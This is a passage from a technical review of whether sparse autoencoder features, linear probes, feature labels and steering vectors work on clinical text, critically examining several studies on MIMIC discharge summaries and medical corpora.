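Even when specialist training improves a dictionary, it may still do worse than a linear probe. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, and dictionary features did worse. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns more generally that better reconstruction may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is for such tasks. Most of the evidence for specialist dictionaries, including the main result for medicine, is about reconstruction.

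There is enough clinical text to test properly whether training a dictionary on it helps. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) trained dictionaries from scratch on 200,000 notes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. The training runs used about 410 million tokens, roughly as many as each of the matched Qwen dictionaries. The dictionaries had 8,192 features, with 64 active per token, and came in three designs. Because all three were trained on the same notes, comparing them doesn't show the value of clinical text. Measuring that would require training a second dictionary on the same number of tokens of web text, with the same width and sparsity, and scoring both on notes from a different hospital. It would be worth training several of each, since differences between random starts could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the training text. The scores should include the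 number of diagnoses for which each dictionary has a usable feature, because reconstruction alone would leave the main question unanswered, as it was after O'Neill and colleagues' work.

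## Whether general dictionaries can detect diagnoses in clinical notes

Dictionaries trained on general text have features that can indicate fairly reliably which organ system a discharge summary is mainly about. The main evidence for this comes from Vaidyanathan and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tested whether these features can detect a particular diagnosis in clinical notes, which is much harder.

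### Seventeen chapters and eleven models

Their discharge summaries come from MIMIC-IV, a recent version of the MIMIC database. Their disease categories are the 17 chapters of the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9), such as infections, tumors and respiratory diseases. Medical coders assign a list of codes to each stay. These lists are noisy because some codes are copied from earlier stays and others are added for billing, so the researchers kept only each note's primary code. They doubted that a model could distinguish thousands of individual codes, so they used only the chapters. They included at most 1,000 notes per chapter, for a total of 8,617.

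The eleven models were five Qwen models and six Gemma models, three of them medical versions, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The dictionaries were the public ones for each family, and none was made for medicine. The Qwen dictionaries have between 65,536 and 131,072 features, and the Gemma dictionaries have 16,384. For the medical models, the dictionaries were those of the general models they were derived from.

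The researchers passed each note's average activation through the dictionary. On half of the notes, they found the feature that best separated each chapter from the others, and they measured its AUC on the other half. At each model's best layer, the best single feature reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 on ten of the eleven models. The scores on the two halves differed by less than 0.009, which suggests that choosing the best of so many features did little to inflate them.

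A single feature performs nearly as well as a probe that uses the whole activation, which is a good result for dictionaries not designed for medicine. Both started from the same averaged activation, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It is hard to say why the Gemma scores are lower, because the models, dictionary widths and activation rules all differ.

The researchers also tested the Qwen models on excerpts from a collection of patient questions, which differ from discharge summaries in length and voice. They used the chapter directions, which combine many features, without refitting them. The last column of the table gives the share of the AUC above 0.5 that remained on these excerpts.

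| Model | AUC on discharge summaries | AUC on patient questions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.868 | 0.815 | 86% |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.691 | 0.646 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.845 | 0.756 | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.823 | 0.709 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.792 | 0.630 | 45% |

All five are well above chance, but they vary widely. An AUC of 0.63 means the direction puts more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order. II-Medical-8B keeps 76% partly because its starting score was lower. The single features, which a reviewer would read, might transfer better or worse than these directions.

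### What the chapter features respond to

A high AUC could come from something trivial, such as the length of a note or the mere mention of a disease. To check this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested each chapter's ten best features on other kinds of text. On bare diagnosis names, only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten fired in the Qwen models. On chapter titles, 1.3 to 2.9 fired, and on discharge summaries from the adjacent chapter in the ICD's order, only 0.3 to 0.6 did. On short sentences about geography, sports and food, an average of at most 0.016 fired. The researchers conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative and can distinguish even neighboring categories.

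The adjacent-chapter result is the most informative because those texts are also discharge summaries, with the same layout and similar vocabulary. However, adjacent chapters are not always medically close. For example, blood diseases come just before mental disorders. The sentences about sports are a weak control because they are only a dozen tokens long, so a feature has far fewer chances to fire than in a discharge summary. A long non-medical document, such as an insurance report, would be a better control.

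The counts are also hard to reconcile with the AUCs. Suppose a feature fires on every note in its chapter and on a share $q$ of some other group of notes. The notes on which it is silent score zero and rank below every note in the chapter, so

$$\text{AUC} \ge 1 - q$$

According to the paper, all ten features fire on full notes from their own chapter. They fire on only 3 to 6% of adjacent-chapter notes, so their average AUC against those notes should be at least 0.94. Yet the best feature's AUC against all other notes is no higher than 0.92 in any Qwen model. The features might fire more often on distant chapters than on adjacent ones, but more likely they miss some notes in their own chapter. The paper justifies the figure of ten on the grounds that it selected the features for their high AUC on full notes, but a feature can have a high AUC without firing on every note in its chapter. A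 feature that fired on 76% of a chapter's notes and on no others would have an AUC of 0.88, but it would miss about a quarter of the patients, like the first-letter features with high precision and low recall.

Averaging the activations over the whole note also favors features that are active throughout it over those that fire on only a few tokens. Suppose a feature for pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, reaches a strength of 20 on five tokens of a 2,000-token summary. Its average is about 0.05, which is probably too weak to be among the 100 features that a Qwen dictionary keeps. A feature that is mildly active throughout cardiology notes keeps its strength in the average. The method may therefore understate what the dictionaries can detect about particular diseases. This bias is also another reason why the selected features rarely fire on a bare diagnosis name.

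The AUC was nearly the same at every depth, starting with the earliest layers, which is another reason to doubt that the features depend on the clinical narrative. A model's first layers do little more than look up the tokens, so whatever separates the chapters there is probably vocabulary. Words like "stent" and "troponin" may be enough to recognize most cardiac notes. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) found that 45.7% of the dictionary's features responded to a single type of token at the first layer of a small model of patient records, compared with 0.5% at layer 6. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead interpret the similar AUC across layers as a sign of a consistent circuit for each chapter. A classifier that only counts words would show how much the features add beyond vocabulary, but their baselines all use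 the model's activations.

Length also remains a possible confound, because discharge summaries from different specialties may differ in length. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the same feature reached an AUC of about 0.99 or more on four of their text datasets. The feature's automatic label described mathematical and programming notation, which had nothing to do with the tasks, and the researchers concluded that it was separating the texts by length.

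Finally, the notes state the diagnosis. According to the paper, its classification prompt includes every section of the summary, including "Discharge Diagnosis", and the detection test presumably used the same text. That section may affect detection less than it seems, because it is a few lines near the end of a long note and these models process text from left to right, so it can't affect the activations on earlier tokens. The header could matter more, because summaries in MIMIC usually begin by naming the hospital service, such as neurology or orthopaedics, which can affect the activations on every later token. It would be easy to delete both and run the test again.

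### The chapter names are shifted

The list of chapters in the paper's appendix doesn't match ICD-9-CM, the American version of the classification. The standard has one chapter for the nervous system and sense organs. The paper lists them separately, which moves every later name down by one and leaves out the last chapter, injury and poisoning. These are some of the rows:

| Codes | Name in the paper | Name in ICD-9-CM | Notes listed in the paper |
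|---|---|---|---|
| 320–389 | Nervous system | Nervous system and sense organs | 568 |
| 390–459 | Sense organs | Circulatory system | 89 |
| 460–519 | Circulatory system | Respiratory system | 1,000 |
| 520–579 | Respiratory system | Digestive system | 1,000 |
| 710–739 | Skin | Musculoskeletal system | 203 |
| 800–999 | Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | Injury and poisoning | 785 |

It is unclear whether the researchers grouped the notes by the codes or by another list that matches the names. Circulatory disease is one of the most common reasons for a hospital stay, so a count of 89 fits the sense organs much better. But the counts in the full table add up to 9,217, not the stated 8,617, so they are poor evidence either way. Elsewhere, the paper does mention an injury chapter when explaining why it excluded fractures from a set of musculoskeletal cases.

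If the researchers grouped the notes by code, the detection results are unaffected, because an AUC doesn't depend on what a group is called. The best "sense organ" feature would be a feature for heart disease. But in the chapter-title test, the researchers may have compared features for heart disease with the words "Diseases of the Sense Organs", which could badly affect the results. The test on bare diagnosis names would have the same problem if the researchers chose the names to fit the chapter titles.

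The classification task is the most vulnerable to labeling errors. The prompt asks the model to pick a chapter by letter, and each option gives a name and a code range that don't always match. A heart attack, for example, has code 410, which falls in option G's range but fits option H's name. If the answer key follows the codes, a model that goes by the names is right only for the first six chapters, or about 40% of the notes by the printed counts. In the four Qwen models without a medical fine-tune, the average probability of the correct letter was between 0.38 and 0.58, which seems low when the note states the diagnosis. The mismatch between names and codes would explain that, although a primary billing code can also differ from the diagnosis that the note emphasizes. The study's steering experiments use the same letters, so they would have the same problem.

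### From an organ system to a diagnosis

Even with the right names, a chapter is far broader than a diagnosis. The circulatory chapter includes heart attacks, strokes, high blood pressure and varicose veins. A feature can seem to detect one of these well without containing any information about it. The blood-thinner feature seemed to detect the drug interaction in this way when the other notes came from dermatology.

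Suppose a feature has an AUC of 0.9 for circulatory disease but can't tell one circulatory disease from another. Of 8,617 notes, 1,000 are circulatory, and 200 of those are about heart failure. To test the feature as a detector of heart failure, one compares these 200 notes with the other 8,417. It gets 90% of the pairs right when the other note comes from a different chapter (7,617 notes) and half of them when it is about another circulatory disease (800 notes):

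$$\text{AUC} = \frac{7617 \times 0.9 + 800 \times 0.5}{8417} \approx 0.86$$

The same feature would have an AUC of 0.5 on a cardiology ward, where all the other patients also have heart disease. A test of whether a dictionary can detect heart failure should therefore take its negatives from the same chapter.

Individual diagnoses are also rarer than chapters, and AUC does not reflect this. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.88, and its scores for cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80% of the cases then flags about 21% of the non-cases. If 100 of 10,000 notes record the diagnosis, the detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags about 2,040 others. That might be acceptable for choosing notes that a doctor will read anyway, but a reviewer could not take a firing feature as evidence that the patient has the disease.

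Two of the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used come closest to testing the detection of single diseases. One consists of biomedical publications about thyroid, lung and colon cancer, and the task is to recognize those about colon cancer. Every method they compared, with or without a dictionary, had an AUC of at least 0.98. In the other, the task is to recognize texts about diseases of the digestive system, and every method had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.69. The narrower category was easier to recognize, so how specific a concept is seems to matter less here than how the texts are written and how good the labels are. The words "colon cancer" probably appear many times in a publication about the disease, but they may not in a clinical note about a patient who has it.

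*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) tested general features on race, which hospital notes rarely state. Ahsan and Wallace ran Gemma 2 models on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and used the public dictionaries with about 16,000 features. They took the highest strength each feature reached anywhere in a note, rather than the average, and trained a sparse classifier on these values to predict whether the patient was Black or white. The feature with the most weight was about references to African Americans. On its own, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model.

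Only 4.3% of the notes mention race, so explicit mentions can't account for these scores. In the notes, the feature also fired on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension, and on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. A feature like this could pass as a detector for gestational hypertension in a test against ordinary notes, and an audit that relied on it could end up sorting patients by race. This is a good reason to read the passages a feature fires on, even when its AUC is high.

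General dictionaries also retain some clinical information that isn't specific to one organ system. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used 60 short case descriptions written to test triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. A classifier trained on dictionary features predicted whether emergency care was among the acceptable answers, with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. But the classifier used all the features together, and there were only 28 positive and 32 negative cases. Urgency may also be easy to recognize from a few alarming symptoms, so the result is weak evidence that the dictionaries have a feature for any one disease.

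In the same study, whether the medical features showed up depended on which tokens were checked. The researchers picked three broadly medical features at each layer, and these fired on the case description whether the model had to answer freely or choose a letter. None of them was active on the last token of the multiple-choice prompt, just before the model answers, where the most active features related to the answer format. Someone monitoring only that token might therefore conclude that the model had ignored the case description, although the medical features had fired a few dozen tokens earlier.

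*Beyond Label Attention* (2024) comes from research on automatic medical coding, which often deals with individual codes and so would be a natural place to test single diagnoses. Its dictionaries are specialist ones, trained on a small medical language model's activations on 38,427 clinical notes, so they don't show whether general dictionaries can detect diagnoses.

### Features against probes

Someone who has labelled notes and only wants to find a diagnosis doesn't need a dictionary, because a linear probe will probably do better. Kantamneni and colleagues make the most thorough case for this. They tested general dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, with subjects ranging from grammar to the occupations of famous people. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a small probe only on those features.

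They then tested whether dictionary probes would help someone who already tries ordinary probes and several other standard classifiers and picks whichever does best on validation data. The dictionary probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it to the options slightly lowered the average AUC on test data.

The researchers had expected dictionaries to help most when labels are few, cases are rare or some labels are wrong, because the features already divide the activation into plausible concepts. All three conditions are common in medicine. The researchers tested training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, shares of positive cases from 5 to 95%, and data with up to half of the labels flipped. Dictionary probes did not improve results on average in any of these settings. The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B.

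The chapter results of Vaidyanathan and colleagues are compatible with this, since their best single features come close to the probe but don't beat it. They prefer features because a person can inspect them and follow them from token to token, which is a reasonable argument for using features in an audit but not in a screening tool.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They added up each feature's strengths over a whole text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a classifier on all the features of a general dictionary. They used no medical text, but on toxic comments, harmful prompts and attempts to get around a model's safety training, the classifier often did better than both a word-frequency classifier and a probe on the activations.

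The comparison favors the dictionary, because its features came from every token while the ordinary probe used only the last one. In a long note, a drug name in the third paragraph may have had little effect on the final token's activations. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters on 60 of their datasets. Dictionary probes limited to the last token outperformed the ordinary baseline on 2.2% of tasks. When they used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, they outperformed it on 19.6%. But this fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could also use all the tokens, by learning which ones to weight most. Turning strengths into yes-or-no values, as Gallifant and colleagues did, made the dictionary probes worse.

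Features may have an advantage over probes when the labels contain errors, although the evidence is a single example about grammar. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical sentences and tested it on a well-known dataset of sentences labeled acceptable or not. A vote among three language models suggested that about a quarter of the labels were wrong. On those sentences, the feature was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the faulty labels. A probe's thousands of weights let it fit errors in its labels, which a single feature can hardly do. Billing codes also contain errors, so when a feature and a code conflict, the feature might sometimes be right about the patient. Only a doctor reading the notes could confirm this, and the overall results with flipped labels suggest that such cases are exceptions.

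"Transferability" in the title of Gallifant and colleagues' paper refers mainly to transfer between languages. They trained a classifier for toxic comments on the features of English text and applied it to other languages, where its F1 was 15 to 20% lower than that of a classifier trained on the target language. The medical equivalent would be to train a classifier on health websites and apply it to ward notes. Gallifant and colleagues leave changes of domain to future work.

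Kantamneni and colleagues examined how single features respond when the text changes, and their clearest example is a feature for living rooms. Its AUC was 0.99 for detecting English sentences containing "living room" but 0.64 on French translations of those sentences, and it did not fire at all on the French phrase. An ordinary probe also held up better than the dictionary probe on most of the eight tasks with changed text.

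Clinical shorthand could also cause features to miss diagnoses. A feature learned from web pages that spell out "congestive heart failure" might not fire on a note that only has "CHF". But the model may represent both terms the same way after a few layers, and then a feature from a later layer would fire on either one.

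## Whether a feature's label stays true on new text

When a feature fires on a clinical note, a reviewer usually sees only the feature's label. A label that is accurate for web pages can be wrong for clinical notes, because the explainer model that wrote it may not have been given examples of the feature's weaker activations or of clinical vocabulary.

### One feature in two corpora

The painkiller feature described earlier actually responds to any drug taken as needed. Suppose the explainer labeled it "taking a painkiller" based on the 40 web snippets on which it fired most strongly. The table shows how well that label works on 1,000 invented snippets from each source.

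| | Web pages | Ward notes |
|---|---|---|
| Fires, painkiller | 90 | 80 |
| Fires, another drug | 10 | 120 |
| Silent, painkiller | 10 | 80 |
| Silent, no painkiller | 890 | 720 |
| Share of firings that fit the label | 90% | 40% |
| Share of painkiller snippets on which it fires | 90% | 50% |
| Correlation between label and firing | 0.89 | 0.33 |

The ten wrong firings on web pages are mostly on hay fever tablets, and they were too weak to be included in the explainer's examples. On the ward, nurses give many other drugs as needed, such as laxatives, and many patients get paracetamol at fixed times, in which case the feature does not fire. The label "drugs taken as needed" would be correct for all 2,000 snippets, but the dictionary would still have no feature for painkillers.

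This problem predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in BERT, an early language model, by reading the ten sentences from each of four text collections that activated each neuron most. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated events, and those from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Someone who read only one of these sets would have labeled the neuron with confidence. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

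Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues say this is partly because each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, where neighboring sentences resemble each other. The sentences furthest along any direction then tend to share a topic. SAE features may be less prone to this because each is inactive on most text, but the researchers' advice to check an interpretation on several datasets also applies to SAE features.

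### Medical labels on other medical text

Bouchacourt and Brison, of the health technology company Doctolib, ran the most direct test in medicine. They trained their dictionaries on embeddings that each represent a whole passage or question rather than a single token. Search systems use these embeddings to match questions to passages. The training corpus, CURE, contains 244,600 passages, mostly from biomedical articles, and 2,000 clinical questions. The main dictionary has 3,072 features, 64 of which are active on each text.

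To label a feature, the researchers showed MedGemma 4B the five passages and five questions that activated the feature most, plus two passages that did not activate it. The same model then read the label and a new text, and estimated the probability that the feature was active on that text. They tested each label on up to three texts where the feature was among the 20 strongest features, and up to three where it was inactive. They generated the labels once, from CURE, and reused them unchanged on five other medical collections.

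The last two columns of the table give search scores out of 100, which are higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Collection | Label correlation | Label AUC | Search, original embeddings | Search, dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 0.440 | 0.739 | 53.1 | 57.1 |
| MIRIAD | 0.334 | 0.677 | 77.2 | 68.8 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.290 | 0.649 | 27.0 | 22.5 |
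| Medical Sciences | 0.286 | 0.651 | 27.8 | 22.7 |
| NFCorpus | 0.257 | 0.635 | 38.2 | 31.9 |
| Biology | 0.226 | 0.620 | 12.7 | 8.3 |

The labels do better than guessing on every collection, but clearly worse on the five unseen ones. Van der Ben and colleagues found that label scores can differ between any two corpora, but that alone is unlikely to lower the scores on all five. The pattern was the same with two other embedding models. One was a version of the first model that its developer had fine-tuned on clinical data, and its labels did not transfer noticeably better.

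Even if a dictionary is trained on medical text, its labels may therefore not hold on other medical text. They could well be less reliable on ward notes, since none of these collections contains hospital records. MIRIAD and NFCorpus, like CURE, come mostly from research literature. The other three pair questions from the website StackExchange with web pages and Wikipedia articles. Similarity of genre doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because NFCorpus, which is about nutrition, did worse than two of the StackExchange collections.

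The scores probably understate the problem in two ways. A feature is scored only if it fires strongly on at least one text in the collection, so features that stop doing so drop out. The researchers scored 2,379 features on CURE but as few as 1,779 on an unseen collection. The test also leaves out weak activations, for which the labels are much less informative. In a separate run on NFCorpus, the average predicted probability was 0.38 when a feature was among a text's five strongest, 0.14 when it ranked between 46th and 64th, and 0.11 when it was silent, so the label barely helped distinguish weak activations from none. Weak activations matter for an audit because an important feature can be weak, like the California feature in Claude that ranked 97th.

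One of the paper's search examples contains a misleading label, although the paper doesn't discuss this. A feature labelled "venous thromboembolism prevention" (preventing blood clots in veins) fires on an NFCorpus abstract about preventing Alzheimer's disease, so it apparently responds to prevention in general. Someone who trusted the label would think the abstract was about blood clots.

Labels can also mislead on the corpus they came from. One question in CURE is which laboratory tests newborns need while taking retinoids, a group of drugs for skin disease. The passage with the answer recommends blood lipid and liver function tests but never uses the word "laboratory", and the feature labelled "laboratory" does not activate on it. That passage ranked 23rd in the results, while one about acne patients ranked fourth.

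Bouchacourt and Brison also asked five medical experts to judge from a label whether a feature would fire on a passage, using 30 features and 30 passages. The experts' average judgment had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the features actually fired. It was right on 27 passages, and in the other three it failed to predict that the feature would fire. But the researchers drew these features from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result shows only that the best labels are good.

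The 0.81 is also hard to compare with the automatic scores, which depend heavily on the scoring model. With Qwen 2.5 3B as the scorer, the correlation was 0.36 on CURE and between 0.12 and 0.24 on the other collections. This drop appeared with all three scoring models, so it is more informative than the absolute values.

The study did not include a dictionary trained on web text, so it can't show whether labels from a general dictionary would be more or less accurate on new text. It is also unclear how far the result applies to dictionaries for chat models, which process one token at a time, because a feature that fires on a single token may depend more on exact wording than one that summarises a passage.

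### Do labels and search results transfer together?

Across the five unseen collections, the label scores correlate with the search scores at between 0.69 and 0.94, depending on the embedding model and the kind of label. Bouchacourt and Brison suggest that the features transfer when they keep their meanings on the new text. If so, a hospital could use search performance, which is easier to measure, as a rough check on its labels.

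Five collections are too few to establish this, because a correlation across five points has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A simpler explanation may be that some collections have clearer topics, which would make them easier both to search and to describe. In the table above, the label scores correlate about as strongly with search performance using the original embeddings (0.84), which don't involve the dictionary, as with search performance using the dictionary features (0.85).

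The relative losses give the researchers' reading some support. The features keep 89% of the original search score on MIRIAD, where labels do best, and 65% on Biology, where they do worst. Measured in points, however, the loss is largest on MIRIAD.

The features did worse than the original embeddings on all five unseen collections. Most of this drop probably comes from describing each text with only 64 features, rather than from a failure to transfer. Training included a loss term that rewarded matching CURE's questions to their relevant passages. Without that term, the features lost 5.2 points on CURE and between 2.9 and 7.9 points on the other collections. With the term and 256 active features, they beat the original embeddings by about a point on Bioinformatics and Medical Sciences. With Google's Gemini embeddings, they did worse on all five unseen collections at every sparsity level.

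### When the feature is at fault

When a feature doesn't fire on text that fits its label, the problem could be the label or the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a bad label from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists features and their descriptions. The label described web development instructions, but texts written to match it didn't activate the feature at all. The feature responded to the programming language Dart, a much narrower topic.

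Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate it, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They ran this test on a general dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

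The new texts that failed to activate a feature were apparently still good examples of it. Human raters who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Absorption is one possible cause of these failures to activate, and a better label wouldn't fix them.

Only about 6% of the well-labelled features were this unreliable, which is reassuring for general text. However, the test excluded features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, which would rule out most features for rare diagnoses. The new texts also imitated the style of the originals. A change of style can stop many more features from activating, as it did when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced full notes with bare diagnosis names. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*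 (2026) argues that, for images, training for reconstruction doesn't guarantee how features behave on new data, and that features that detect an unfamiliar concept may cover only part of it.

### Rewriting the labels from specialist text

The obvious remedy for a bad label is to keep the general dictionary and write new labels from specialist text. O'Neill and colleagues did this when they compared Gemma Scope with their medical dictionary, labelling the features of both from medical exam questions. They sampled snippets across the whole range of activation strengths, which should help with weak activations. The Gemma Scope labels shown in their paper accurately predict when the features fire on such questions.

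It is unclear how much the new labels helped, because the labels that Gemma Scope's features already had were not tested. Relabelling can also make a label too narrow. For example, one of the new labels is "Image and Imaging in Medical Contexts", but the explainer was given only medical text, which can't show whether the feature also fires on text about other kinds of images. The label may therefore be accurate for medical charts but wrong for other text.

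Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to a proper comparison. They used a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B that was trained on chatbot conversations, with labels written from the same kind of text. They tested these labels on the Pile, quantitative biology abstracts and GPT-5 answers. A language model judged whether each document had the property in the label, and the researchers compared its judgments with whether the feature fired. The F1 scores were similar on all three, and they conclude that the features are fairly robust to a change of domain.

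This result does not necessarily contradict the Doctolib one, because the tests covered different kinds of features. Jiang and colleagues sampled only features that fire on more than 10% of the documents in a collection, which would exclude most features for a single disease. Features that common are likely to be about style, structure or broad subjects, which change little between domains.

In a separate search test, rewriting all the labels using text from the Pile and chat data improved results on collections similar to those two sources. The researchers infer that search works best on text similar to the text used for labelling. Some labels sounded right but performed badly on the biology abstracts. For a query about engineered organisms and gene circuits, the top feature's label was about genetic modification and bioengineering, but the feature-based search had an average precision of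 0.162, against 0.440 for a search using ordinary embeddings.

New labels can be wrong too if the explainer writes them in one pass and nobody tests them. In *SAGE* (2025), a language model proposes several explanations, tests them on the feature and revises them, partly to catch features that respond to more than one kind of text. In clinical text, this testing might show that the painkiller feature also fires on laxatives.

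No study seems to have relabelled a general dictionary from clinical notes and asked clinicians to rate the results. The closest is *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), whose dictionary was trained on patients' measurements over time instead of text. Four hospital clinicians rated 30 machine-written labels. Their average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5, but agreement between them was only fair. A common source of disagreement was labels that named a specific cause, such as "cardiogenic shock" (shock caused by the heart) when the measurements couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

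These ratings are weaker evidence than the Doctolib experts' predictions because the clinicians saw the same example patients as the model that wrote the labels. They were judging whether each label fit those examples. A reviewer looking at the web snippets for the painkiller feature would probably have given its label a 5.

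## Whether steering vectors work on medical tasks

Steering a model on a medical task can test two things. Researchers may find a direction on general text, such as one for honesty, and add it to the model's activations while it processes medical text. Or they may use medical labels to find the direction and take only the feature dictionary from general text. The second test is easier to pass, because researchers can use the labels to pick out whichever general features happen to be useful.

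Most of the medical evidence relies on medical labels. Vaidyanathan and colleagues build their directions from labelled discharge summaries and general dictionaries. Basu, Patel and colleagues (*Interpretability without actionability*, 2026) also start from labelled medical cases but train their own dictionary. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, 2026) train their dictionary on radiology models.

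### Pushing a model towards the right organ system

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ask a model to read a discharge summary and answer with the letter of one of 17 disease chapters. At the last token, they change the activation $h$ at one layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{v}_C$$

where $\hat{v}_C$ is the direction for the note's own chapter, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is the strength. They choose the layer and strength on half of the notes and measure how much the probability of the right letter rises on the other half. Because each note gets the direction for its own chapter, the researchers are in effect supplying the answer. The experiment can show that the model responds to the direction, but it can't show that the model has become better at diagnosis.

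The probability could rise for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis, so the researchers describe four controls. They shuffle the chapter labels before building the directions, to see whether the procedure finds a helpful direction even for arbitrary groups of notes. They add another chapter's direction, which should help just as much if any push towards medicine helps. They add random directions of the same length, to measure the effect of merely disturbing the model. They also add the direction that most directly raises the right letter's score at the output, in case the chapter direction works only by favouring a letter.

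The probability of the right letter rose by 0.04 to 0.08 in the Qwen-family models and by 0.02 or less in the Gemma models. The confidence interval includes zero for two of the Gemma models. The table covers the eight models for which random directions were tested at the same setting. Its last column comes from a separate experiment in which the model was told in the prompt that it was a specialist in the right field.

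| Model | Probability of right letter before steering | Change with chapter direction (points) | Change with random direction (points) | Accuracy gain from specialist role (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 42.2% | +6.9 | −2.5 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | −1.7 | +3.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 9.9% | +0.6 | −3.5 | +7.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 44.3% | +1.5 | +0.5 | +8.2 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.6 | +0.9 | +7.4 |
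| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 32.1% | +0.2 | −3.2 | +11.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.1 | +0.1 | +4.7 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 49.6% | +1.9 | −0.6 | +5.9 |

The paper subtracts the effect of steering with random directions from the total effect and calls the difference "chapter-specific". This can make a small benefit look large when random directions make the answers worse. For Gemma-3-4B-pt, the paper reports a chapter-specific effect of 4.1 points, but 3.5 of those points come from the harm done by random directions.

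Beating random directions may also be too easy a test, at least for Qwen models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered a Llama model and a Qwen model with vectors of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and no other vector exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random vector 0.18, but three vectors for other tasks had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. The wrong-chapter control is therefore more informative than the random one, but the paper's main table of classification results gives numbers only for random directions.

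The control for the answer letters is more convincing. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter directions were almost perpendicular to the letter directions (cosine similarity 0.003), and adding the letter directions did not reproduce the effect. However, the mismatch between chapter names and code ranges in the prompt means that steering may sometimes have made the wrong letter more likely, so the reported effects could be too small.

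The Gemma results may also be weak because the push was too small. In all six Gemma models the best strength was 100, the largest the researchers tried. They later measured the typical difference between chapters, which had a length of 667 in Gemma-3-4B-it but only 18 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A push of 100 is therefore about 0.15 times the typical difference in the Gemma model and 5.5 times in the Qwen model.

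### Free-text diagnoses

For the free-text experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues scaled the push to the size of these differences and applied it at every token while the model wrote its own diagnosis. They tested three models on 1,624 notes each and again supplied the right chapter. The two middle columns below follow from the paper's totals, on the assumption that its count of changed answers covers only changes between right and wrong. (The p-values fit that assumption.)

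| Model | Net gain per hundred notes | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.1 | 46 | 28 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 2.3 | 87 | 49 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 1.2 | 69 | 49 | 0.080 |

Random directions didn't help, and the wrong chapter's direction made the answers worse. These results are better evidence than the letter task's that the direction's medical content matters. But the gain is small, and steering made about three correct diagnoses wrong for every five it corrected.

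The researchers justify supplying the chapter by arguing that a hospital usually knows which department a patient is in. But cardiology wards also have patients with pneumonia, and the steering vector would push the model in the wrong direction for them.

### Would a prompt do better?

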